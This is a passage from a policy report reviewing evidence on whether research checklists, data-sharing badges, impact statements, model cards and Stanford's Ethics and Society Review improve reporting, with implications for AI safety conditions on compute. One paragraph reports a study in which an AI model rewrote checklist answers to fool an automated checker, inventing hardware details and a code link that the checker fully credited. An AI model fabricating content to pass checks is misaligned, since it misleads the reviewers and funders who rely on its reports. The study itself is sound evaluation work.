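Funders receive data management plans because they ask for them before paying out any money, when an application can't succeed without one. The data are due years later, when the funder has paid out nearly everything and the student who understood the files may have left. In the three-choice model, the funder is almost certain to notice a missing plan but often has almost no chance of noticing missing data.

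The pharmacy group's incentives would change in the same way between planning its tests and reporting the results. In both the Oregon and Alaska studies, researchers shared data from about a quarter of the projects. AI groups might do better, since testing can help them build the model, whereas data sharing usually comes after the interesting work is over.

Posting trial results was easier to enforce because a university's central office could see which results were missing and chase them. Staff at the US National Library of Medicine, which runs the registry, also check each submission for apparent errors, gaps and inconsistencies before posting it. The results in the inspector general's audit went online after an average of 14 days. A registry for model evaluations could employ staff to make similar basic checks.

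Funders don't have to follow up on some requirements, because researchers meet them by using a system as normal. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for analysing patients' health records, publishes the code for each analysis as part of its standard workflow. According to *OpenSAFELY*, all 59 completed papers from the platform that were in the PubMed database in January 2024 had shared their code, compared with under 0.5% in medical research in general. The code already exists when the analysis is finished, so publishing it takes almost no extra work. A supercomputer centre could likewise publish the log of every safety test run on its machine, but researchers would still have to write the tests and choose to run them.

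## Experiments with checklists, badges and journal rules

British universities posted far more of their trial results after MPs put pressure on them, but without a comparison group nobody can say exactly how much of the rise the pressure caused. A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random who faces a new requirement, so other influences should affect both groups about equally. Journals can run such trials fairly easily because they handle thousands of papers a year, and several have tested checklists or rewards on some of their authors.

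### A checklist that nobody checked

Reports of animal experiments often omit details that readers need, such as whether the researchers assigned animals to treatments at random. The ARRIVE guidelines, published in 2010, list what a report should contain. Many journals endorse them, but endorsement alone has done little to improve reporting.

Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested a stronger measure at the journal *PLOS ONE*. Between March and June 2015 they randomly divided 1,689 papers on animal research into two groups. The journal handled 844 of them as usual. For the other 845, it told authors that their paper could not go forward until they had completed an ARRIVE checklist, listing the page where the paper covered each item. In practice, staff asked twice at most, let papers through without a checklist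 and never compared the checklists with the papers. Authors, editors and reviewers did not know about the trial.

The journal accepted 672 of the papers. Assessors marked each one against 38 requirements without knowing which group it belonged to. No paper met all of them. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant requirements in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other. Compliance clearly improved on only one requirement, describing the animals' food, lighting and similar conditions, which 74.1% of papers in the checklist group met, compared with 52.1% in the other group. Authors can add such details in a sentence or two without admitting to any weakness in the study.

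The trial could have missed smaller improvements. Hair and colleagues designed it to detect large changes, such as a rise from 30% to 50% on a single requirement, and they corrected strictly for testing 38 requirements. In the checklist group, 41.5% of papers reported whether the researchers had assigned animals at random, compared with 29.1% in the other group, but the team did not test this difference formally. Almost the same share of papers in each group reported on blinding, which means that the person measuring the results doesn't know which animals had the treatment.

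This is close to what the three-choice model predicts when a funder demands a document and nobody reads it. Authors sent a checklist with 301 of the 332 accepted papers (91%) in the checklist group, so an official who counted checklists would have called the policy a success. The policy also delayed papers, which took a median of 13 days to reach an editor instead of nine.

### The checklist at *Nature*

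In May 2013, *Nature* and its sister journals began requiring authors in the life sciences to complete a checklist. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared articles submitted before and after the change, and matched them with articles on similar topics in other journals. Assessors checked whether the authors had covered random assignment, blinding, how they chose the number of animals, and whether they left any out of the analysis.

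Among the *Nature* group's articles on live animals, the share covering all four points rose from none of 203 to 31 of 189, or 16.4%. In the other journals it was one of 164 before the change and one of 189 after it. The results for individual points show what lay behind the rise:

| Precaution | Authors said whether they took it, before | After | Authors said they took it, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
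| Random assignment | 10% | 68% | 2% | 11% |
| Blinding | 6% | 63% | 4% | 23% |
| Calculating the number of animals needed | 4% | 64% | 2% | 15% |

For random assignment, the last two columns count only authors who described their method.

Authors met the standard if they reported that they had not taken a precaution, and most of the improvement came from such admissions. These help readers, who can trust a result a little less if they know that nobody was blinded. Under a similar AI condition, the pharmacy group could comply by stating on its model card that nobody had tested the model on children's doses. That statement would be useful to a hospital, but it would not make the model any safer.

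The smaller rises in the last column don't prove that researchers had become more careful either. Authors had finished most of their experiments by the time they saw the checklist, so they could mention blinding they had already done, but it was usually too late to introduce it. They could still run some checks, such as testing their cell cultures for mycoplasma, a bacterium that often contaminates them. Among articles using cell lines, the share reporting a recent mycoplasma test rose from 1% to 26%. Some authors may have run the test because the journal asked, while others may have mentioned a routine one.

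### Why the two checklists had different results

Enforcement is the most likely explanation. Hair and colleagues describe the *Nature* checklist as part of an organisation-wide effort that heavily involved editors, whereas *PLOS ONE* only asked for a document. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* reports that *Nature* would not send a paper to reviewers until it had the checklist, and asked for an updated one with each revision. The main *Nature* study instead reports that authors completed the checklist during revision.

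Authors' checklist answers can be unreliable, so somebody needs to compare them with the paper. The main *Nature* study cites an earlier audit of clinical trial reports in which the authors' checklist matched the published article for only one of six studies.

Still, nobody randomly assigned strict enforcement to one journal and lax enforcement to the other. The *Nature* checklist had ten items, compared with ARRIVE's 38 requirements, and an author close to publishing in *Nature* has a strong reason to do what an editor asks. Editors and reviewers there may also have become more interested in these issues at the same time for reasons unrelated to the checklist.

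Another weakness is that most of the comparison journals were much less selective than *Nature*. The largest contributor was *PLOS ONE*, with 47 articles. Reporting might have improved at other prestigious journals too. However, the study that describes *Nature*'s stricter procedure compared *Nature* with *Cell*, a similarly prestigious journal that had no such checklist, and also found that the checklist was associated with better reporting. *Stroke*, which began requiring similar details in 2009, had reached about the same level of reporting as the *Nature* group.

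Even with this effort, the *Nature* journals fell far short of the researchers' original target of 80% for covering all four points. Judging the articles took 35 trained assessors 17 months, and on one question about statistics two assessors agreed no more often than chance would predict. Officials who read safety evaluations would probably also disagree about what counts as adequate, unless the funder defined it precisely.

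### Badges for open data

Some journals reward authors for sharing data instead of requiring it. In January 2014, *Psychological Science* began to offer a badge, a small symbol at the top of the article, to authors who put their data in a public archive. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues, 2016) examined all 2,478 articles reporting experiments or observations that this journal and four other psychology journals published between January 2012 and May 2015. At *Psychological Science*, authors reported open data in an average of 2.5% of articles before the badges and 22.8% afterwards, with the figure reaching 39.4% in the first half of 2015. At the other four journals, the average fell from 3.3% to 2.1%.

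Articles with a data badge also had complete data more often. All 46 had data at the stated location, and for 38 the data looked complete. In the journals without badges, 37 articles listed a website or archive for their data, but Kidwell and colleagues found complete data for only six.

Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett (2020), in *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?*, tested badges in a randomised trial at a medical journal. The trial began with 160 papers. For half of them, the team sent an email offering a badge for sharing the data publicly. For the other half, the email discussed data sharing but didn't mention badges. After the team excluded some papers, including those the journal rejected, two of the 57 papers in the badge group had open data, as did two of the 54 in the other group.

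The trial was too small to show that badges are useless. Its results are consistent with anything from a large drop in sharing to a rise from about 4% to about 26%, which would be as big as the average increase in psychology. *BMJ Open* also offered its badge to authors in a single email, while *Psychological Science* displayed badges on its articles and website and in its weekly emails. Medical researchers also have to consider patients' confidentiality, and in each group 56% of authors said their data were available on request. But few authors in the trial shared their data, even though they had volunteered for a study of data sharing and so were probably keener on it than most.

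So the trial doesn't refute the psychology study, but that study had its own weaknesses. The four comparison journals make a change across all of psychology an unlikely explanation for the rise, but they don't rule out other changes at *Psychological Science* itself. Kidwell and colleagues considered whether the badges had attracted a different set of authors. They thought this implausible because the journal rejected about 93% of submissions and had received many of the 2014 papers before it announced the badges. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show which part of the scheme worked. The journal had also told authors exactly what counted as open data and had editors check that they met the criteria. Authors with tidy data may also have been more likely to apply for a badge, which would make badged data look better even if the badge had changed nobody's habits.

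Later studies suggest that the psychology result was unusually good. Rowhani-Farid and colleagues cite one that found the rise at *Psychological Science* had stopped by 2016. They cite another in which badges at the journal *Biostatistics* were associated with only a 7.6% increase in data sharing and no increase in code sharing.

A badge is also weak evidence of the quality of the work. *Incentivising research data sharing* describes an attempt to reproduce the numbers in 25 articles with data badges. The researchers succeeded for nine articles on their own and for six more with the authors' help, but could not fully reproduce the numbers in the other ten. In the *BMJ Open* trial, the team took three minutes on average to confirm that a dataset existed and would open, but did not check whether it was relevant or complete.

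### Data rules and citations

Christensen, Dafoe and colleagues (2019), in *A study of the impact of data sharing on article citations*, used the dates when 17 leading journals began to require authors to post their data. Each date separates articles that are otherwise fairly similar, much as an experiment would. The study's figures on sharing matter more to a funder than its better-known result on citations.

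Across journals that had adopted a data rule, the share of articles with posted data ranged from 0% to 83%, with a mean of 35%. At two journals known for relatively strong enforcement, the *American Economic Review* and the *American Journal of Political Science*, the share rose from less than a quarter before the rules changed to about 70% immediately afterwards. A gradual change in researchers' habits would not easily explain such a sudden jump.

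Christensen and colleagues conclude that an unenforced rule has about the same effect as no rule. That may be right, but they don't report how many authors shared data at the other journals before those journals adopted their rules, so a mean of 35% could be an improvement. Journals that enforce their rules may also differ in other ways, such as having more staff.

Across the 17 journals, articles published just before and just after the new rules received about the same number of citations over the next five years. For the two stricter journals, the team estimated that sharing data brought an article 97 extra citations in the longer run (standard error 34). The average article had about 100.

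To get that figure, they used the rule's start date as what economists call an instrument. Suppose a new rule raises the share of articles with data by 50 percentage points and average citations by 48. If the rule affects citations only by making authors share data, the extra citations all go to the half of the articles whose authors shared because of the rule, or about 96 each.

The assumption seems doubtful for the economics journal. When the journal changed its rule, it also began to publish more experiments and more work from the most prestigious universities, and either change could have raised citations. With economics articles alone, the estimate was 235 or 673 extra citations, depending on whether the team included conference papers, so it is weak evidence of how large the benefit is.

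If the benefit is real, it would add to *b* in the three-choice model, since researchers would gain something from following the rule. But the benefit took more than five years to appear. A doctoral student deciding whether to spend a week on a safety evaluation would probably give little weight to citations that far off.

### Reminders, templates and automated checks

Researchers have also tested several cheaper ways to get authors to follow reporting guidelines. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of the Most Important Reporting Guideline Items*, by Speich, Mann and colleagues, describes two randomised trials at medical journals, one with reports of clinical trials and the other with plans for them. Some reviewers got a reminder of the ten most important items that authors tend to leave out. The reminders did not make the published articles more complete.

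Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues, in *Reminding Peer Reviewers to Comment on Reporting Items*, went back to the reviewers' comments to find out where the effect had disappeared. Reviewers who were reminded had asked for more of the missing information. But the journals rejected many of the papers, and authors didn't always make the requested changes to the rest. A funder that sent comments on a weak safety evaluation would likewise need to check that the group had acted on them before releasing more GPU hours.

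Help with writing has also had disappointing results outside the classroom. In *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) gave some health researchers a Word template with the relevant guideline built in and only recommended the guideline to others. Of 130 participants, 37 returned a finished paper. Papers written with the template fully reported 57% of the guideline's items, compared with 50% for the other papers, but with so few papers the true difference could be anywhere from 5 points worse to 18 points better.

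Struthers and colleagues also describe two earlier trials. In one, students in a supervised session wrote more complete reports when they had a writing aid. In the other, across 46 journals, authors got an online checklist after submitting their papers, and it made no detectable difference. The difference in timing and supervision may matter to a funder planning to hand out a ready-made safety test. The test should reduce the work, as assumed in the three-choice model, but some groups may never open it.

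Software could make close checking affordable. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested whether language models could judge if reports of clinical trials followed CONSORT, the standard guideline for such reports. The models could not reliably spot missing items or flaws in the methods, which a funder would want them to find. AI has improved a lot since then, so current models may well do better. The study did not test whether authors write better reports when they know software will check them.

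### A funder that checks every draft

Aligning Science Across Parkinson's (ASAP), which funds research on Parkinson's disease, requires its grant holders to send it their papers before publication. *From policy to practice* explains the procedure. Software from DataSeer lists the datasets, code and laboratory materials in the draft and notes which of them the authors have shared. A curator turns this into a list of things to fix, and ASAP staff exchange comments with the authors until the paper complies.

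Thibault, Cobb-Lewis and colleagues, in *A Funder-Led Intervention to Increase the Sharing of Data, Code, Protocols*, compared the first draft and the published version of 102 papers that came out between January 2024 and April 2025:

| Research output | First draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| New datasets in an archive | 21% | 88% |
| New code in an archive | 15% | 72% |
| New laboratory materials registered | 22% | 78% |
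| Protocols shared or clearly identified | 35% | 81% |

These increases probably exaggerate the effect of the checks. Many authors leave such tasks until just before publication, so some would have deposited their data anyway. The study had no comparison group, and its researchers work for the organisation that manages ASAP. The final figures are still impressive. In the survey by Lawrimore and colleagues, only 22.1% of Wellcome's papers had an open data statement. That survey counted articles and missed a lot of data, but these flaws are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

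ASAP updated its detailed requirements in a December 2025 handbook (ASAP, 2025), so the policy is still in use, but it covers few papers. *From policy to practice* describes 35 research teams, and the 102 papers work out to about 77 a year. UKRI's researchers published 28,398 articles in 2024, roughly 370 times as many. Britain's AI supercomputers are much closer to ASAP's size, with 414 projects in their early phase. UKRI could conceivably have someone read every safety evaluation from those machines, though it could never do so for every paper it funds.

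### Journals' powers and funders' powers

Most of these studies took place at journals, whose powers differ from a funder's. A journal can refuse a finished paper that its authors want to publish, and they can often fix the problem within days. A funder has nothing so immediate to withhold once a project has used its computing hours. But authors who dislike a journal's rules can submit elsewhere, just as the pharmacists could move to a local cluster.

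Funders can also act earlier than journals or the AI conferences that now use checklists. Hair and colleagues mention evidence that researchers who describe their methods poorly when applying for permission to experiment on animals also describe them poorly when they publish, and suggest that a request made when a paper is submitted may come too late. None of these trials tested a request made before the research began, so they may underestimate what a funder could achieve.

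These studies also measured what authors reported or shared, not whether the research became more reliable. For AI models, a funder could measure the result more directly by randomly choosing which projects had to pass a close check of their evaluations, then having independent testers put the same dangerous questions to all the released models. Hair and colleagues calculated that they needed about 200 published papers in each group to detect a rise from 30% to 50% in compliance with one requirement. A national computing scheme with several hundred projects might be just large enough for a trial of that size, if most of them released a model.

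## Checklists, impact statements and model cards in AI research

AI researchers already have some experience of such requirements, because since 2019 their conferences have asked them to fill in checklists, think about possible harms and document what they release. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, where reviewers read whole papers, so the organisers have much the same power over authors as journal editors. The best-documented cases come from NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), one of the largest AI conferences, and from conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language.

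### The impact statements of 2020

In early 2020, NeurIPS told authors to include a section on the broader impact of their work, covering good and bad consequences for society. Prunkl and colleagues recount that the organisers wanted researchers to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure". The section did not count towards the page limit, and researchers submitting very theoretical papers could write that it did not apply to them.

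*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement had 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest said only "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Some of that paper's authors worked mainly on its ethical analysis. In 185 papers (10%), the authors effectively opted out.

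| Main subject of the paper | Opted out | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

Three-quarters of the theorists wrote a statement even though they were allowed not to. But Ashurst and colleagues used a lenient standard, counting any statement of more than 60 words as a genuine attempt.

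Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of the statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Bias or fairness came up in 24%, privacy in 19.3%, the environment in 10%, jobs in 6.3% and effects on the media, such as fake news, in 6%. These figures include benefits as well as harms. The privacy figure, for example, covers promises of better privacy as well as warnings of surveillance, so fewer than a fifth of the statements can have named a harm to privacy.

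Some authors named specific risks. One group, which had built an algorithm to help plan the work of community health workers, warned that a worker's data-entry error could lead to a wrong recommendation and that automated calls might replace some of the workers. Other authors described the benefits at length and then added a line about possible misuse, for example that any method of this type could have military applications. Some said their work had no negative effects.

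### Objections and replies

Many researchers disliked the requirement. In a survey described by Nanayakkara and colleagues, researchers saw the statement as a burden. Most of the 50 respondents had submitted papers to NeurIPS that year. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the vast majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Only 16% had asked anyone else for help. However, some supporters of the requirement said the most valuable part was the thinking it prompted.

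Researchers also didn't know how reviewers would judge the statements. One official page ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, while the call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds. These rules were compatible, since NeurIPS had a separate ethics review, but authors could easily have thought they conflicted. A poor statement could have consequences, but very few authors faced any. Reviewers and organisers passed 13 papers to ethics advisers. NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted another seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

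A more basic objection was that computer scientists lack the training to predict social effects. Prunkl and colleagues compare the task to asking ethicists whether a method is computationally feasible, and warn that shallow answers could make ethics look trivial. The organisers linked to two unofficial guides, one of which had sample statements. But their own guidance was brief, and researchers in the survey said they had wanted examples.

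The organisers of the 2021 conference reviewed the requirement using a survey of authors and a workshop. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. They replaced the separate section with a checklist, which asked whether the paper discussed any potential negative effects on society. Authors could put that discussion anywhere in the paper, but it counted towards the page limit, and they could fill the extra page NeurIPS allowed with other material.

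### What the NeurIPS checklist asks

By 2024 the checklist had 15 questions, most of them about whether readers could understand and reproduce the research. One is about the research's positive and negative effects on society. Another is whether authors have described safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. A third is whether they have documented any new models or datasets, and the guidelines for this question call for a structured template, similar to a model card, that covers training, licence and limitations. None of the questions is about whether authors tested a model for harmful behaviour.

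The guidelines also tell authors that reviewers have instructions not to penalise honesty about limitations, which authors may fear will get a paper rejected.

According to the instructions reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), NeurIPS will reject any paper without a checklist before reviewers see it. Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "NA" (not applicable or not available) to each question and give a reason of one or two sentences, even for "NA". Reviewers see the answers and treat them as one factor in their decision, and NeurIPS publishes the final version of the checklist with the paper.

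In 2025 NeurIPS also began to require a machine-readable description, in the Croissant format, for new datasets in its datasets and benchmarks track. Software can quickly confirm that the file exists and has the right fields, but it can't as easily check whether the fields are accurate. The pharmacists could fill in every field and still not mention that only 2% of their questions concern children.

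### Did the NLP checklist improve reporting?

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 submissions to four NLP conferences that used a similar checklist in 2020 and 2021. The checklist asked whether papers reported details that others would need to repeat the work, such as the number of parameters in each model and a link to the code. Authors had to complete the checklist to submit a paper, but they could answer "No" to every question.

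An earlier team had read 50 papers from a 2018 conference and recorded which of these details they contained. For eight of the ten items that Magnusson and colleagues could compare, the share of papers with the information was higher after the checklist was introduced. But the later figures came from authors' own answers, which probably overstate what the papers contained, whereas the earlier team had checked the papers. The answers also changed little from one conference to the next, so any improvement seems to have come early and then stopped.

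Magnusson and colleagues cite a study of NeurIPS 2019 that suggests how much authors exaggerate. Authors said that code was available for 38.8% of submissions, but the figure fell to 27.7% when reviewers checked, so more than a quarter of the claims failed the check. In the NLP data, authors claimed to link to code in 46% of submissions. If they exaggerated as much, the true figure would be about 33%.

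In 8.2% of submissions, authors gave the same answer to every checklist question, usually "Yes". Papers with more "Yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but those with only "Yes" answers were accepted less often than this trend would predict. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many of these authors were just trying to finish the checklist quickly, and that reviewers judged the paper rather than the checklist.

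Reviewers did value some of the practices on the checklist. They rated papers with code as clearly more reproducible, and 77% of reviewers at two of the conferences found the checklist at least somewhat useful. But papers with and without code had nearly the same chance of acceptance, so authors had little to gain from releasing code before the decision. Many seem to have waited, since 74.4% of the final papers at NeurIPS 2019 linked to code. A funder that looked only at interim reports might likewise underestimate how much its researchers eventually share.

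### Informative and empty answers

The NLP conferences later adopted a broader form, the Responsible NLP Checklist, with questions about risks, privacy and the treatment of people who label data. EMNLP, one of the largest of these conferences, published the completed forms for its 2025 papers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed all 3,214 forms.

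Main-track authors were much more likely to report technical details than to discuss ethics. When asked, "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?", 53% did not answer "Yes". Only 223 answered "No", so most of the rest presumably chose "N/A", which needs no explanation. By contrast, 90% of the NeurIPS papers in 2020 had some kind of impact statement. That figure includes statements that mentioned only benefits, and the conferences differ, but a form that lets authors choose "N/A" may well produce less discussion than a section they have to write.

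The pharmacy group could answer the question about risks in any of these ways:

| Answer | Reason given | What a hospital would learn |
|---|---|---|
| N/A | None | Nothing |
| Yes | See "Limitations" (a section about the small amount of training data) | Nothing about harm to patients |
| No | We use public data and standard methods, so we foresee no particular risks from this work | That the group probably did not look |
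| Yes | Section 6 reports unsafe answers to 31 of 300 questions, mostly on children's doses | Where the model fails |

The second answer resembles some that Jinnath and Zhao found, in which authors cited their limitations section as evidence that they had discussed risks, although the section covered only technical matters.

Authors who answered "No" were supposed to explain why. Of 2,074 such answers in the main track, 44.9% had an explanation of ten words or fewer, or none at all. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that length is a rough measure of quality, because a short reason can be good. They recommend a minimum word count, but a worthless explanation can be long enough to pass, as the pharmacists' third answer, with 16 words, probably would.

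In 15.5% of the main-track forms, authors contradicted themselves. For example, some said that they had not used or created any data, code or models, then said that they had documented them. The form's design is partly responsible for this apparent carelessness, because it could have hidden the second question after a "No" to the first.

Jinnath and Zhao did not systematically check the "Yes" answers against the papers. Their dataset links the answers to the sections that authors cited, so someone could now do this. Until someone does, the 47% who said they had discussed risks is best treated as an upper limit on the share who did.

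### AI tools that check the answers

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI checklist assistant that NeurIPS tested in 2024. Authors could upload a draft with its completed checklist before the deadline. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4 processed the paper, the answer and the official guidelines, then indicated whether the answer or the paper needed improvement. Only the authors saw the results.

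The assistant reviewed 234 submissions and suggested improvements to at least eight of the 15 checklist answers in each. Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using it, about 70% said it was useful and the same share planned to change their paper or checklist. These authors had volunteered, and they were even more enthusiastic before using it. In 20 of the 52 survey responses that described problems, authors said the assistant was inaccurate, and in 14 they said it was too strict. It sometimes asked for information that was already in the paper, and it mistook one author's thought experiment for a real one.

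Much of the improvement may have been to the checklist answers. Of the 35 respondents who described the changes they planned, 14 mentioned better explanations in the checklist and only six mentioned more detail about experiments, data or computing. Authors submitted 40 papers a second time, and they had rewritten at least one checklist explanation for 39 of them. More than half of the rewritten explanations were at least twice as long as before. Goldberg and colleagues did not compare these authors with a similar group that lacked the assistant, so some might have made the same changes anyway.

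To test how easily someone could fool the assistant, they also told another AI model to rewrite the authors' explanations using the assistant's feedback, without changing the papers. After up to three attempts, average scores had risen on 14 of the 15 questions. The model invented a description of the hardware in one case and a web address for the code in another, and the assistant gave both answers full marks.

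If the pharmacists could see the funder's automatic checker and resubmit as often as they liked, they could revise the description of their test until it passed. AI systems are far more capable now than in 2024, but this helps people who write empty answers as well as those who check them. A better safeguard is to run the checker on something harder to fake than a paragraph.

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit in which AI agents examined the evidence for 74 figures and 59 tables in 36 conference papers. One agent checked each result and another verified the check, while people compared the regenerated figures with the originals. After human approval, the audit raised 20 issues in ten of the papers. In a second round, the agents recommended closing 15 of them.

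The agents spent only 6.34 hours running commands in the first round, or about 11 minutes per paper. This leaves out people's time, but it suggests that rerunning results could be affordable even for a funder with hundreds of projects. The team also repeated the audits of the ten papers, once with completed checklists and once with blank ones. The authors' answers helped the agents plan what to investigate and decide what authors needed to do. A checklist can therefore guide an inspector, even if nobody should accept it as proof. An audit like this would show whether the pharmacists' code produces the results they reported, but they might still have asked the wrong questions.

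### Model cards on Hugging Face

Many researchers release their models on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share and download them. The site encourages developers to write model cards and offers guidelines, but in 2022 fewer than half of its nearly 75,000 model pages had one. Those that did accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, used a program that looked for keywords to find out what the 32,111 cards contained:

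| Section | All cards | 100 cards of the most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers most often filled in the training section, which described work they had already done. Even a completed section could contain little information. About 12% of the limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as a warning that the model was not a clinical diagnostic tool.

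About 85% of the environmental impact sections in model cards matched text inserted by Hugging Face's automatic training tools. This made environmental impact one of only two sections, along with training, that became more common over time. If a supercomputer centre filled in parts of a card automatically, the number of completed sections would be a poor measure of how much thought researchers had given to safety.

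Liang and colleagues also tested whether a fuller card attracts more users. They chose 42 popular models whose cards were missing or had no more than 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote new cards averaging almost 600 words. For comparison, the team randomly picked 92 similar models and left their pages unchanged. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change.

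They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in downloads in the comparison group from the change in the group with new cards. For example, if downloads rose by 20% for models with new cards and by 5% for the others, the estimated effect would be 15 percentage points. This removes trends that affect all the models equally, such as a seasonal rise in interest. Liang and colleagues found that the new cards led to a moderate increase in downloads.

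This is some evidence that documentation benefits the people who write it, which would raise *b* in the three-choice model. But the employee took only about 40 minutes per card, hardly long enough to run a serious safety evaluation. The study therefore shows that users like a more informative page, but not how downloads would change if developers disclosed there that a model often gives dangerous advice about children's doses. Developers might reasonably fear that downloads would fall.

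A later study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), found much fuller cards. Of the 100 Hugging Face cards it examined, more than 90% covered evaluation metrics, the model's architecture and the computing power it needs. About 60% covered out-of-scope uses, and only about 20% covered interpretability, which is how well people can understand why the model gives its answers. The two studies used different samples and definitions, so the rise in evaluation from 15.4% to over 90% isn't a reliable measure of improvement. An evaluation metric can also be an ordinary accuracy score rather than a measure of safety. Still, both studies found a similar imbalance between technical details and safety information.

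None of these figures separates university models from those of companies or hobbyists. The most downloaded models were more likely to cite research papers and had fuller cards, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign of strong links with academia. But popular models have more users asking for information, and companies publish research papers too. To find out how its own researchers compare, a funder would need to list their models before introducing a condition.

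### Asking at the end or at the start

Conferences can reach far more researchers than a single funder. About 94% of the NeurIPS papers in 2020 had at least one author from a university, and the impact requirement applied to all of them, whoever funded the work. Conferences can also change the rules for everyone within a year. But they miss some of the groups that most need help. The pharmacists might publish in a pharmacy journal and never see the NeurIPS checklist. A condition attached to computing time would still apply to them.

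Conferences also ask for impact statements late in a project. Nanayakkara and colleagues think that most authors wrote theirs near the end of the research, partly because NeurIPS announced the requirement when many projects were well advanced. Before the pharmacists collect their training data, a funder could ask how they will test children's doses, when it would still be easy to add more questions about children.

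Asking about impacts early does not guarantee careful answers. NSF has long judged grant applications partly on their broader impacts, and Prunkl and colleagues report complaints about the quality of what applicants write. They also note that funders' criteria tend to emphasise public benefits, which gives applicants little reason to mention risks. UKRI dropped its separate "Pathways to Impact" section because it wanted researchers to build impact into the project itself. For the pharmacy group, this would mean putting the safety test in the work plan, with staff time and GPU hours set aside for it, instead of describing possible risks in a separate box.

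A funder could still use the conferences' forms. If a project leads to a NeurIPS paper, its authors have to complete the checklist anyway, so the funder could accept a copy as part of the final report. The funder would then only need to ask how the authors tested the model for harmful behaviour and what they found, which the checklist leaves out.

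## Case histories of whether required practices spread

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) awards grants to the university's own researchers. Since 2020, it has required applicants to complete an Ethics and Society Review, which covers possible harms, before it releases any money. The review assesses plans rather than finished models, but it is a funding condition on academic AI research. Two older cases from outside AI show what can happen over a longer period. A British health funder tied money to a gender equality award and later dropped the rule, and geneticists came to share data routinely under several kinds of pressure at once.

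### How Stanford's review works

American universities' existing ethics boards, known as institutional review boards, protect research participants. Under federal rules, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying research findings. A group that trains a model on public data may therefore need no ethics approval, however people later use the model. According to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*, the new review grew out of an email in which the philosopher Debra Satz pointed out this gap.

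Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the procedure, which they designed and ran:

1. Applicants attach a short statement to their proposal, usually about a page, on the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world.
2. HAI judges the research as usual and forwards only the proposals it wants to fund.
3. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments.
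4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which researchers must respond.
5. Those researchers reply in writing or meet one of the panel's chairs, sometimes more than once, until the panel is ready to recommend releasing the money.

The discussion with researchers takes one or two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. If the two sides can't agree, HAI's leaders make the final decision.

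Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, which gives applicants their instructions, suggests covering each risk in three parts: what could go wrong, what researchers in the field should do about it, and what this project will do. The pharmacy group might write that parents could use its model to choose a child's dose, and that developers should test medical models on every group likely to use them. It might then commit to adding 500 questions about children and keeping the model private if it fails them. The organisers asked for concrete commitments because early applicants had tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

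One of the larger proposals was for an AI tutoring system. The panel asked whether schools might use it to replace teachers, whose data would train it, and whether it would learn to favour students who were already likely to stay in education. The researchers promised to design it for classrooms with a teacher present and to test it with different groups of students. Both promises could affect the finished system, and an outsider could check whether the team kept them.

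Another team wanted to build a sensor to detect stress at work. It acknowledged that employers or repressive governments might use the sensor for surveillance, but at first said only that it would take privacy seriously. After a meeting, the team explained how it would protect its data, but did not address what might happen once a company sold the technology. The panel accepted a promise to explain the privacy features in every paper from the project, though keeping that promise would not necessarily make the sensor harder to misuse.

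### What researchers said had changed

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked researchers for a response on all six large proposals and on ten of the 35 smaller "seed" grants, and three of the seed grants went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41, so the threat of losing a grant was not tested, though it may have made researchers take the questions seriously.

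For 26 of the 35 seed grants, at least one panel member raised a risk that the researchers' statement had left out. These included 18 of the 25 projects that the panel approved without asking for a reply. Researchers most often wrote about who was missing from their data, while the panel most often raised harms to particular groups. This evidence comes from the documents, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. A second reader can identify risks that researchers leave out, but researchers can read a good comment without changing their work.

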